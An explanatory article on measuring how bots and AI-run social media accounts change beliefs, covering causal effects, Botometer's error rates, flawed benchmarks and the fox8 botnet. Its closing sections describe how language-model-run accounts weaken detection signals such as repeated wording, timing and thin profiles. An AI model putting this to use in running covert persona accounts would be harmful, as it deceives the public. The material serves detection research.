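# Measuring how much automated accounts change people's beliefs

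## What it means for an automated account to change a belief

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account whose posts or actions come mainly from software. The software may only repost every message with a certain hashtag, or it may write replies, follow strangers and upvote posts. Bots multiplied on Twitter (now X), which opened in 2006 and let outside programs post through it. In 2010, as Gorwa and Guilbeault recount in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), somebody used a small network of bots to smear a candidate in a special election in Massachusetts. Researchers have since reported bots around the Brexit referendum and around elections in the United States and France. Evidence that bots manipulate voters is scarcer than the wide acceptance of the idea suggests. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sponsored a review of 82 studies of influence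 operations (organised and usually covert attempts to sway a public). Carnegie's introduction to the review, in an extract reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, describes research on whether such operations alter beliefs or votes as "limited and scattered".

Measuring the effect of automated accounts requires identifying which accounts are automated and determining how they affected people. Doing one does not accomplish the other. A platform with a perfect list of its bots would still not know whether anybody believed them. An experimenter who builds her own bots does not have to detect them, but she learns only about the bots she built.

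### Bots, AI-run accounts and troll accounts

Most older bots follow scripts, posting prepared messages or copying other people's, and cannot hold a conversation. An AI-run account is a bot whose words and choices come from a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, so it can answer a stranger, keep up a persona and adapt when something fails. A person runs a troll account under a false identity, often for pay. It is not automated, though newspapers often call such accounts bots.

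Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to what Meta believed was an influence-for-hire business in Israel. Clusters of automated accounts in the network used AI to write comments relevant to each post, which made the network's main pages look busy.

Many cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (June 2026) described people, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for posts in the voices of ordinary Americans and for code to automate logins across several platforms. A person picked the topic, and a model wrote the posts. Researchers call accounts that combine human and automated control cyborgs, but Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg. A broadcaster's account that posts headlines automatically and that an editor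 occasionally checks could be classed as a bot or a cyborg.

Studies of "bots" therefore often contain all of these, partly because the campaigns they study do. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes a single Russian operation that uses bots, trolls and anonymous platforms. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bot. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) excludes trolls, but one of the studies it reviews included sock puppets, which are false identities usually run by a person. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls the Russian campaign of 2016 a "human-driven botnet", although paid staff ran it. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention a 2017 experiment in which the experimenter operated the "bots" by hand.

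Outside researchers rarely know who or what runs an account, so they rely on detectors that score how bot-like its behaviour looks. These detectors mistake some people for bots and some bots for people. *You are a Bot!* (2023) identifies a mismatch between what a study defines and what it measures as a frequent source of invalid results in social media research. The mismatch matters particularly for persuasion because, in 2016, a paid troll could argue with a doubter but a scripted bot could not. An effect that a study credits to "bots" may therefore come mostly from accounts run by people.

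### From account to behaviour

Suppose somebody sets up 1,000 automated accounts before a referendum to spread the false claim that the government has already decided to ignore the result. For the claim to affect the vote, the accounts have to post it, a platform has to show the posts in people's feeds, and a person has to notice one. She then has to believe the claim, or believe it more than she did before, and act on it, for example by staying at home on polling day. Researchers call her contact with the posts "exposure", but some mean that she actually saw one and others mean only that she could have, because she followed an account that shared it.

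The table gives invented figures for two such campaigns.

| Link in the chain | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Views | 2,000,000 | 300,000 |
| People with a post in their feed | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| People who read one | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| People who newly believe the claim | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who vote differently or stay at home | 60 | 20 |

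Campaign A has forty times as many posts as Campaign B but a tenth as many converts. Most of its views come from other bots and from a few people who see the claim repeatedly. Nearly all of Campaign B's converts, however, had already decided how to vote. An observer could not infer the last two rows from the first three.

Real campaigns show gaps of this size at the early links. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, bought 10,000 accounts for AI agents to run but had only about 1,000 in working order, according to its co-founder in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation from September 2026. He described the project as defensive research and said the agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement. In August 2026 X announced a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about American data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found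 and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X did not explain what the rest were doing or how many people the 200 had reached.

The number of posts is a poor guide to the number of readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributes this to some of the accounts already being popular. Among the networks that Meta removed in 2026, one from Ukraine and Bulgaria had 16 Instagram accounts with about 500 followers in total, while one from Iran had 31 accounts with about 79,400.

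Even follower and view counts may overstate an account's real audience. OpenAI examined an X account with 17,000 followers whose first owner had posted for three days in 2014 and then stopped. The account became active again in mid-2024 under a new name. This pattern is typical of hijacked accounts, so the followers may never have chosen the new content. According to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates.

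The later links are harder to observe. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations*, point out that a person may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. They cite a 2018 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was close to zero. Those were conventional campaigns, so the estimate does not directly apply to bots, but it does make it unsafe to assume that people who receive a message are persuaded by it.

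Some of the best-known numbers about bots concern only accounts and posts. Ferrara (2017), in *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion*, estimated that at least 400,000 bots took part in the Twitter discussion of the 2016 American election and wrote about 19% of its tweets. Even if the estimate is exactly right, bots may have written a larger or smaller share of the tweets that any given person read.

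### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that the 1,000 accounts changed beliefs means comparing what people believe now with what the same people would have believed had the accounts never existed. Nobody can observe what they would have believed, which is called the counterfactual, so every study has to find a substitute for it, and a study is about as reliable as the substitute it uses. The same people's beliefs a month earlier are a poor substitute. If belief in the claim rises from 20% to 24% while the bots are active, a minister's clumsy interview in the same month could have caused the entire increase.

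Langlois-Berthelot and Janin also define influence by the counterfactual, but they count only changes in behaviour. That is too strict for measuring changes in belief. A woman who becomes convinced that the government will ignore the referendum, but still votes as she had planned, has changed a belief.

People who never met the bots are also an unreliable substitute because of confounding, a difference between them and the people who did that exists for other reasons and can be mistaken for an effect of the bots. For example, 60% of the people who met the bots might believe the claim, against 20% of everybody else. People who meet political bots tend to spend longer online and follow angrier accounts, and perhaps 58% of them would have believed the claim anyway. In that case, the bots account for only 2 points of the 40-point gap, and the other 38 come from differences that already existed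 between the groups.

Operators make confounding worse when they post about worries that people already have. In its report on the data-centre posts, OpenAI judged that the operation had tried to exploit existing concern about energy prices, and found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. A survey might well have found that people who saw those posts were more hostile to data centres than people who did not, because many of them would have been hostile already.

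Interference occurs when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome. In *Interpretation of the individual effect under treatment spillover*, Crawford, Morozova and colleagues (2019) give the examples of vaccines, cash transfers and education programmes, which may each affect people who never received them. Similarly, a man might read the bots' claim and repeat it to his sister, who has no social media account. If a study counts the sister as unexposed, its comparison group includes someone the campaign has reached. This shrinks the gap between the groups, so the study will understate the campaign's effect.

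### Three different effects

Because of interference, "the effect of the bots" can also mean three different things. Let $Y_i(z, c)$ be person $i$'s belief, equal to 1 if she accepts the claim and 0 if she does not, where $z$ is 1 if she encounters the bots herself and $c$ is 1 if the campaign runs at all.

The effect on people who met a bot is the average of $Y_i(1,1) - Y_i(0,1)$ over those people. In campaign B that is 2 percentage points, or 1,000 converts among 50,000 people.

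The average effect over everyone is the number of those converts divided by the whole electorate, most of whom never saw a post. If the electorate has 5 million voters, 1% were exposed, so a 2-point effect among them is an average effect of 0.02 points over everyone.

The total effect is the difference between the country with the campaign and the country without it. It is the average over all voters of $Y_i(z_i,1) - Y_i(0,0)$, where $z_i$ records whether person $i$ actually met the bots, and it includes effects that spread from person to person. If the 1,000 converts persuade 500 others, the total is 1,500 people, or 0.03 points. The total could also be negative. If the posts were so crude that people who saw them warned their friends, and 1,200 voters who would otherwise have believed the claim rejected it, the campaign would lose 200 believers overall despite persuading 1,000 of the people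 it reached. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) makes the same point about policy programmes in general, where harm that spreads to others can outweigh a benefit to those who take part.

The statistical literature uses slightly different terms. In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a "total effect" is the effect on a person who is exposed and also surrounded by exposed people. The effect on the whole group is the "overall effect", which is the closest match to what "total" means here. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) adds that an overall effect is defined only for a particular way of assigning the treatment. Bots therefore have no single overall effect, so the same 1,000 accounts would produce a different number if they were aimed at pensioners instead of students.

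An experiment can estimate the first of these effects by showing people a bot's posts and then questioning them. The claim that bots swung a referendum is about the total effect, and about votes as well as beliefs. An ordinary opinion poll cannot settle that claim, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, a hundred times the total effect in campaign B.

### Belief and its stand-ins

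Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the closest measure is a person's answer to a well-made survey question. The accuracy of that answer depends on the person's honesty and the question's wording. Because surveys are slow and expensive, many studies use something else as a measure of belief.

Likes and reposts are the easiest measure of belief change to collect, but bots can manufacture them, and the Israeli network posted automated comments for that purpose. People also repost claims to mock them. The tone of posts is unreliable too. Ferrara scored election tweets from −4 to +4 with a program that, in earlier tests, detected positive emotion with about 61% accuracy and negative emotion with about 73%. Even with a perfect program, a furious post about the referendum claim could come from a believer or from someone angry at the lie, and people who read without posting have no tone to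 score. Votes matter more than engagement or tone, but ballots are secret, and a campaign can keep people from voting without changing their opinions.

Some operators seem to want survey answers themselves. Meta found that ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, had promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, in the United States while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Without a comparison group, those surveys could not have shown the operators what effect the articles had.

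The measured effect also depends on when people are questioned. A questionnaire given five minutes after a message cannot show whether a change in belief lasts. Of campaign B's 1,000 converts, perhaps 300 would still believe the claim a week later. That decline matters little if the vote is tomorrow, but a great deal if the concern is trust in elections generally. A short experiment can also underestimate the effect. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI-run accounts to settle into communities and shift discussion gradually over long periods, which a short experiment would miss. This is still a projection. To test it, researchers would have to question the same people again after months and compare them with a group that the accounts had still not reached. Such a group gets harder to keep the longer people go on talking to each other.

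## How bot detectors work and how often they are wrong

Botometer, a free detector from Indiana University, was the most popular tool for finding bots on Twitter from 2014 until 2023, when it stopped scoring live accounts. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) described the first version. Much of the published research on political bots still depends on Botometer's scores.

### From an account to a score

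Botometer is a supervised classifier, a program that derives its sorting rules from accounts that somebody has already labelled as bots or humans. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, a tutorial by three of its developers, explain how the fourth version worked. It downloaded an account's 200 most recent tweets, along with other people's tweets that mentioned it, and converted them into more than 1,000 numbers called features. These covered:

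- the profile, such as the account's age, the length of its screen name and whether it still had the default picture
- timing, such as how much the gaps between tweets varied
- the network, such as how many accounts it followed for each one that followed it
- the text, such as the number of verbs, nouns and adjectives and the emotional tone

The text features worked only in English, so Botometer also returned a "universal" score that left them out.

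The program then ran the features through a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes/no questions. One tree might check whether an account tweets more than 100 times a day and, if so, whether it is less than a month old. The tree then outputs "bot" or "human". If 70 of 100 trees output "bot", the score is 0.7.

Version four had a separate forest for each known type of bot, plus one for humans, because bots differ from one another more than people do. Fake followers, for example, stand out by how many accounts they follow, and older spambots by their advertising language. The forest with the clearest result determined the score. A new type of bot might match none of the known types and so get a low score.

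A score of 0.7 does not mean that an account has a 70% chance of being a bot, although users very commonly read it that way, according to Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, a handbook chapter by the Botometer team. The team started showing scores on a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage this. For people who did want a probability, it added the Complete Automation Probability (CAP), which uses Bayes' theorem:

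$$P(\text{bot}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})}{P(S\mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})+P(S\mid \text{human})\,(1-P(\text{bot}))}$$

$S$ is the score and $P(\text{bot})$ is the share of all accounts that are bots, which the team set at 15%. Suppose a certain score is ten times as common among bots as among humans. An account with that score has a 64% chance of being a bot if 15% of all accounts are bots, but a 34% chance if only 5% are. The CAP's accuracy therefore depends on the 15% figure, which was the top of the 9–15% range the team had estimated in 2017. According to CNetS's *Botometer V4*, the CAP in version four became the probability that an account with a given score or higher is a bot. This makes it an estimate of precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

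### Where the labels come from

The team trained version four on 14 collections of accounts. In about half of them, people had looked at the accounts and decided which were bots. In others, the label depended on where the accounts came from, so celebrities counted as humans and followers bought from a vendor counted as bots. Nearly half of the 37,575 bots in the collections came from a single set of spam accounts that posted links to pornographic sites, while the set named "political-bots" had 62.

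Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the tutorial that even experienced researchers cannot classify many accounts. Some of the datasets also contradict each other. When the team built BotometerLite, a faster version that uses only profile data, they tried every combination of eight candidate datasets and got the best results from a combination of five.

Labelling errors can also have a political slant. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that human labellers are more likely to label an account a bot if they disagree with it. For similar reasons, *You are a Bot!* warns against using Twitter users' accusations that an account is a bot as training labels.

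### What changed in 2023

Botometer depended on free access to Twitter's data, which Twitter ended in 2023 after Elon Musk bought the company. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed the detector's logs and found that checks by individual users fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July. The service returned in 2024 as Botometer X, an archive. It holds BotometerLite scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *botometer*, the documentation from OSoMe, the Indiana observatory that runs it. Users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*. The archived scores can't be used to assess accounts opened in 2024 or later, or older accounts that have changed hands since the data was collected.

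Researchers now mostly train their own models, often on labelled data from before the cut-off. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) names TwiBot-20, with 229,573 users, and TwiBot-22, with close to a million, as the larger benchmarks. The newest detectors for TwiBot-22 are graph neural networks, which use the connections between accounts. But TwiBot-22's labels came partly from older detectors. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), the dataset's creators combined eight hand-crafted labels with the output of seven classifiers. A new model could match those labels perfectly and still repeat the older classifiers' mistakes.

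Other researchers look for groups of accounts that act together, for example by posting the same links within seconds of each other. This can expose accounts that look normal individually, but Yang and colleagues point out in the handbook chapter that not all coordinated accounts are automated. Paid trolls or enthusiastic volunteers may also coordinate their posts. Elmas describes recent work that applies this approach to video platforms, and other work that looks for changes in an account's behaviour over its lifetime. An account's history is harder to fake than its text, which matters more now that language models can write the text.

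### How often Botometer was wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real bots it flags, and its specificity is the share of real humans it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the cut-off score above which a researcher calls an account a bot. With a higher cut-off, the detector wrongly flags fewer humans but misses more bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version three of Botometer on 4,134 accounts whose status they considered clear. The humans included 516 German and 502 American politicians. The bots included 27 that tweeted in German and 928 other accounts, most of which identified themselves as bots, often with their code online. The remaining 2,161 accounts came from Botometer's own training data. The test should have been easy, since a person could have classified most of these accounts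 with little trouble.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser first calculated Botometer's AUC, a common measure of detectors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94 for an earlier version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.85 for all the accounts together, 0.93 for American politicians and bots, and only 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots. But the AUC does not depend on how rare bots are, so it does not show how many flagged accounts are human. To find that out, they resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied cut-offs that earlier studies had used.

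| Accounts | Cut-off | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | Score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and self-declared bots | Score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All five datasets | CAP of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and self-declared bots | CAP of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

At a cut-off of 0.76, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged were human, and it missed four out of five bots. These figures imply a specificity of about 97.5%, meaning that it wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of humans. Precision was still low because humans far outnumbered bots. If bots made up 5% of accounts instead of 15%, precision at the same cut-off would fall to about 30%.

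Scores also changed from day to day, since they depended on the latest tweets. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores daily for three months in 2019. Among the self-declared bots, 27.2% scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A study that scored its accounts in a single week might therefore have classified different accounts as bots a month later.

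Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts went automatically to Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted, so the reply is unconvincing for these accounts. However, the error rates do not apply to Twitter as a whole, because politicians and self-declared bots are both unusual. They do not apply to version four of Botometer either, because the developers sensibly responded to the criticism by adding the study's politicians and bots to its training data. Those accounts can no longer serve as an independent test.

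### Why detectors do well on benchmarks

Version four had an AUC of 0.99 when the developers trained it on part of their labelled data and tested it on the rest. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues at MIT investigated why such results are so common. Schutzman told Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, that they had wanted to study harmful information and needed to remove bots first. An off-the-shelf model sorted bots from people with 99% accuracy on the first dataset they tried, and the researchers assumed they had made a mistake.

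The researchers then replaced the complicated models with decision trees of at most four levels. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a single yes/no question classified accounts correctly 98% of the time. One question that worked was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose researchers had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes. The question therefore separated accounts by how they had been collected rather than by any general difference between people and bots.

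Other datasets had similar quirks. In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best published model. The dataset's creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In a dataset from 2011, the date an account opened was a strong clue, probably because Twitter kept removing spammers, so few spam accounts in the dataset were more than a month old.

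A bot-detection rule based on earthquakes doesn't help classify accounts from other datasets. To test how widespread this problem was, Hays and colleagues trained models on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. It was between 52% and 57% in six of the ten tests. It was between 77% and 84% in three others, where the left-out dataset shared accounts with the training data or came from researchers who had collected it in a similar way.

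One objection is that these models used only four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, while Botometer used more than 1,000. The researchers got similar results for pairs of datasets when they used every feature the two had in common, though this was still far fewer than Botometer had. Each dataset may also cover a different type of bot, which is the reasoning behind version four's separate forests. But even among spambots, a simple tree could tell which of seven datasets an account came from with 97% accuracy. Because spambots from different datasets had little in common, adding more datasets of the same sort may not help much.

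### The developers' reply and their advice

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and did not find a single social bot among them. They concluded that such studies had only investigated Botometer's mistakes. Their conclusion covers only automated accounts that malicious people run to manipulate opinion, so some of the accounts could still have been automated for harmless reasons. Inspection can also miss a bot that imitates a person well.

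In the tutorial, Yang and colleagues accuse some unnamed critics of picking small sets of accounts with high error rates to discredit the whole field. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that bots do not exist, but it does not justify an estimate of how many bots there are, which depends on the error rate among the particular people in the sample, however unusual they are.

The developers recommend more caution than many researchers have shown in using the tool. They advise researchers to score accounts soon after collecting their tweets, use the score that suits the language, and label some accounts from their own data by hand to choose a cut-off. Researchers who cannot label accounts should repeat the analysis with several cut-offs. The tutorial shows why the choice of cut-off matters, using tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple shares. The share of tweets from likely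 bots was larger for the cryptocurrencies at a cut-off of 0.5 but larger for Apple at 0.7, because many accounts tweeting about the cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, while more of those tweeting about Apple scored near 1.

The developers prefer to avoid cut-offs and compare the distribution of scores between two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser disagree, because groups with the same share of bots had differently shaped distributions in their data. German politicians might look more automated than American ones even if neither group contained a bot. Comparing distributions is reliable only if the humans in both groups would get similar scores, and researchers have to check some accounts by hand to find out whether they do. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking every flagged account where possible, and otherwise a random sample.

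### From flagged accounts to the number of bots

Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans. That is 925 accounts, or 9.25% of the total, and only 49% of them are bots. Anyone who reported the flagged share as the share of bots would give an estimate nearly double the true share.

The two error rates in this example are easy to confuse. The detector flags 5% of humans, but 51% of the accounts it flags are human. The Botometer tutorial uses "a false positive rate of 10%" to describe a cut-off at which 10% of flagged accounts are human, although the term normally refers to the share of humans flagged.

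If the error rates are known, the true share of bots follows from the flagged share:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the example, the estimated share of bots is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5%. But if specificity is 91%, the same 9.25% of accounts flagged implies that only 0.3% are bots, and if it is 90.75%, the estimate falls to zero because false positives would account for every flag.

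Researchers therefore have to know the specificity precisely. If they check the detector on 200 people from the same population and it flags 10, they would estimate the specificity at 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true share of bots could be from about 1.5% to 8%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,800 people. The formula also becomes unreliable for detectors that barely beat guessing. A balanced accuracy of 55%, typical of the MIT tests on unfamiliar datasets, makes the denominator 0.1, so an error of 1 point in specificity shifts the estimated share of bots by roughly 10 points.

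Error rates from one study may not be valid for correcting the bot count in another. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite a study that used a cut-off of 0.76 and classed 9.9% of the followers of German parties as bots. Correcting that figure with the error rates Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found at the same cut-off gives about 42% if the rates come from all five datasets, and about 98% if they come only from German politicians and self-declared bots. Nearly all the followers are unlikely to have been bots. It is more likely that Botometer's error rates were different for ordinary followers than for politicians.

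### How the errors affect estimates of influence

Detection errors can also distort a study of what bots do to people. Suppose everyone in a study received one reply from a stranger, and the researchers compare people whose reply came from a flagged account with people whose reply came from an unflagged one. With the detector from the example, 49% of the first group really heard from a bot, as did 0.6% of the second. The groups differ by 48 percentage points in actual contact with bots, while the researchers assume that they differ by 100. In general:

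$$\text{measured difference}=\text{true difference}\times(\text{precision}+\text{share of unflagged accounts that are human}-1)$$

The multiplier is 0.486 + 0.994 − 1, or about 0.48. If replies from bots raise belief in a false claim by 2 points more than replies from humans do, the measured difference will be about 1 point. Detecting this smaller difference takes more than four times as many people. Researchers who know the multiplier can divide the measured difference by it to recover the true one, but this also roughly doubles their margin of error.

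The multiplier would be much smaller if the researchers counted people as exposed whenever they followed at least one flagged account. Someone who follows only 20 humans has a 64% chance of following one that the detector wrongly flags, assuming its errors are independent. For someone who follows 100 humans, the chance is over 99%. Almost everyone who uses Twitter regularly would therefore count as exposed to bots, even if Twitter had no bots.

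The formula holds only if the detector's errors are unrelated to the outcome. Readers of humans wrongly flagged as bots must have the same opinions as readers of other humans, and readers of the bots it misses must have the same opinions as readers of other bots. This is unlikely for political opinions, because people who post angrily all day are more likely to look automated and to have readers who already agree with them.

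Suppose the 475 wrongly flagged humans in the example are all committed partisans, and half of the people who hear from them believe a false claim. Only 20% of people who hear from bots or other humans believe it, and none of the accounts has changed anyone's mind. The study would find that 35% of people who heard from flagged accounts believe the claim, compared with 20% of the rest, and would report a 15-point effect of bots when the true effect is zero. Dividing by 0.48 would increase the error to 32 points.

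When a detector misses bots, researchers can miss a real effect. The missed bots tend to resemble people and may be the most persuasive. If the 450 flagged bots only repost hashtags while the 50 unflagged ones hold conversations, researchers could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the whole campaign had failed. Hand-checking can reveal such problems if researchers calculate error rates separately for accounts with different opinions and levels of activity, rather than a single overall accuracy figure.

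### Testing public claims about the number of bots

The best-known dispute about how common bots are came when Musk tried to withdraw from buying Twitter in 2022. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022) reproduces Twitter's reply to him in court. Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in on a given day and could be shown ads. Human reviewers examined about 100 of these accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter, using private data as well as public posts. Musk's side objected that 100 a day was far too few.

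Twitter was right that this objection is a statistical mistake, because a random sample of 9,000 gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The estimate's weakness was the reviewers' accuracy, which a larger sample would not improve. If they never mistook a person for a bot but missed half the bots, a finding of 5% would mean the true figure was 10%. Twitter warned that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

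Musk's experts used Botometer to estimate that a third of "visible accounts" were false or spam in early July 2022, and argued that at least 10% of Twitter's daily users must therefore be false or spam. Twitter replied that they had scored a different set of accounts from the one its estimate covered, and that Botometer had rated Musk's own account a likely bot. Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle* reported that Kaicheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, told the BBC that the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything". The figure settles little because, by the correction formula, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would flag 33% of accounts if 5% were bots. Both sides' figures could have been accurate counts of what each had measured.

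Claims about the share of posts written by bots need even more care. The estimate that bots wrote about 19% of tweets on the 2016 American election also came from Botometer, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note. If a detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of people in a discussion with no bots, and those people tweeted ten times as often as everyone else, it would attribute about 20% of the tweets to bots. The error could also be smaller for tweets than for accounts, since the politicians whom Botometer wrongly flagged were mostly inactive. Finding out which was true in 2016 would require checking who wrote the flagged tweets.

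The same problem affects a claim from the 2026 American midterms. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported on Cyabra's analysis of Georgia's race for governor. Cyabra is a company that looks for online manipulation. In periods including debate week, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts that it classified as inauthentic. It also found hundreds of accounts with signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other, but did not establish who ran them or why they attacked both candidates.

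The table shows the true share each claim would imply if the detector had 90% sensitivity. For Georgia, the error rates would have to be those for replies, so a few people who reply often could change them a lot.

| Specificity | 9.25% flagged (invented example) | 25% flagged (Georgia replies) | 33% flagged (Musk's experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.3% | 27% | 36% |
| 95% | 5% | 24% | 33% |
| 91% | 0.3% | 20% | 30% |
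| 80% | Impossible | 7% | 19% |
| 70% | Impossible | Impossible | 5% |

"Impossible" means that, at that specificity, the detector would have wrongly flagged more humans than the total number of accounts it flagged, so its specificity must have been higher. Cyabra's figure could be roughly right or several times too high, depending on how often its detector mistakes people who argue about Georgia politics for fake accounts. Even if the figure is exactly right, "inauthentic" is broader than "automated" and can include troll accounts. One in four is also a peak, since the claim was "as many as", so the share over the whole campaign was probably lower.

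## Detecting accounts run by language models

Scripted bots leave traces that Botometer could often recognise, such as the same sentence posted hundreds of times at regular intervals from an empty profile. A language model removes many of these traces. But anyone who runs 1,000 accounts for one purpose leaves other traces that better writing does not remove. Most of these are visible only to the platforms or to the companies that run the models.

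### What a language model changes

| Signal | Effect of using a language model | Who can see the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | Much weaker, since the model can reword every post | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Regular timing | Weaker, since replies depend on when other people post | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Thin profile | Much weaker, since AI can supply photos and a biography | Anyone who can open the profile |
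| Common links, targets and followers | Little change while the accounts promote the same things | Platforms, and researchers with bulk data |
| Shared devices, internet addresses and payments | No change | Platforms, and partly web hosts |
| Account creation records | No change | Platforms, though the opening date is often public |
| Prompts and outputs | A new signal, which scripted bots never produced | The company that runs the model, if there is one |

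A profile is now weak evidence that an account belongs to a real person. One Russian network gave its accounts AI-generated photos and videos of the same invented people, along with supporting biographies and research articles. All the influence networks that Meta described in its August 2026 report used generative AI in some way, even if only for profile pictures.

The signals in the lower rows can also mislead. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the operators of an Iranian network hid their location by sending all their traffic through services in the United States and Canada. Meta still concluded that behavioural detection works against campaigns that use AI, because behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis had exposed the networks in its report. This is weak evidence, since Meta could examine only the networks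 it had found and could have missed many more.

### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, a botnet on Twitter could be identified because its accounts tweeted the stock replies ChatGPT used to decline some requests, in which it called itself an AI language model. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

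Most of the 9,112 accounts probably belonged to people. Yang and Menczer, who had both worked on Botometer, checked 100 of them and judged that 76 were humans sharing something ChatGPT had written. Among the others, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which had no connection to the real news site fox8.com. Somebody had registered all three domains within two days in February 2023, and the sites shared an IP address. In total, 1,140 accounts linked to at least one of the sites, and Yang and Menczer named those accounts the fox8 botnet.

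Individually, the accounts were fairly convincing. Most were over seven years old, and they had 74 followers on average. Many posted selfies copied from Instagram or other websites. About a quarter of their tweets were original, and the rest were replies, retweets and quotes. They mainly promoted cryptocurrencies, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

Searching for apologies finds only accounts whose operators publish a model's output without checking it. All 1,140 accounts had made this mistake, but their recent tweets contained only 1,205 apologies and similar slips, barely more than one per account. If most of these accounts slipped only once, others in the same network probably never did, so the botnet probably had more than 1,140 accounts.

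The search also produced a biased sample of the operator's requests. About 81% of the slips came from requests for harmful or hateful content, but Yang and Menczer point out that such requests are the most likely to produce an apology. A model without safeguards would produce few apologies, even if its operator were careless.

### Tests on the fox8 accounts

With a cut-off at the middle of its 0–5 scale, Botometer missed nearly all the language-model accounts, whether it used the overall score or the separate scores for each type of bot. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts behaved much like people.

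Yang and Menczer then tried two programs for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero gave almost every text a score near zero, even the apologies. OpenAI's detector gave the apologies high scores, but its scores for the accounts' other tweets were spread over the whole range.

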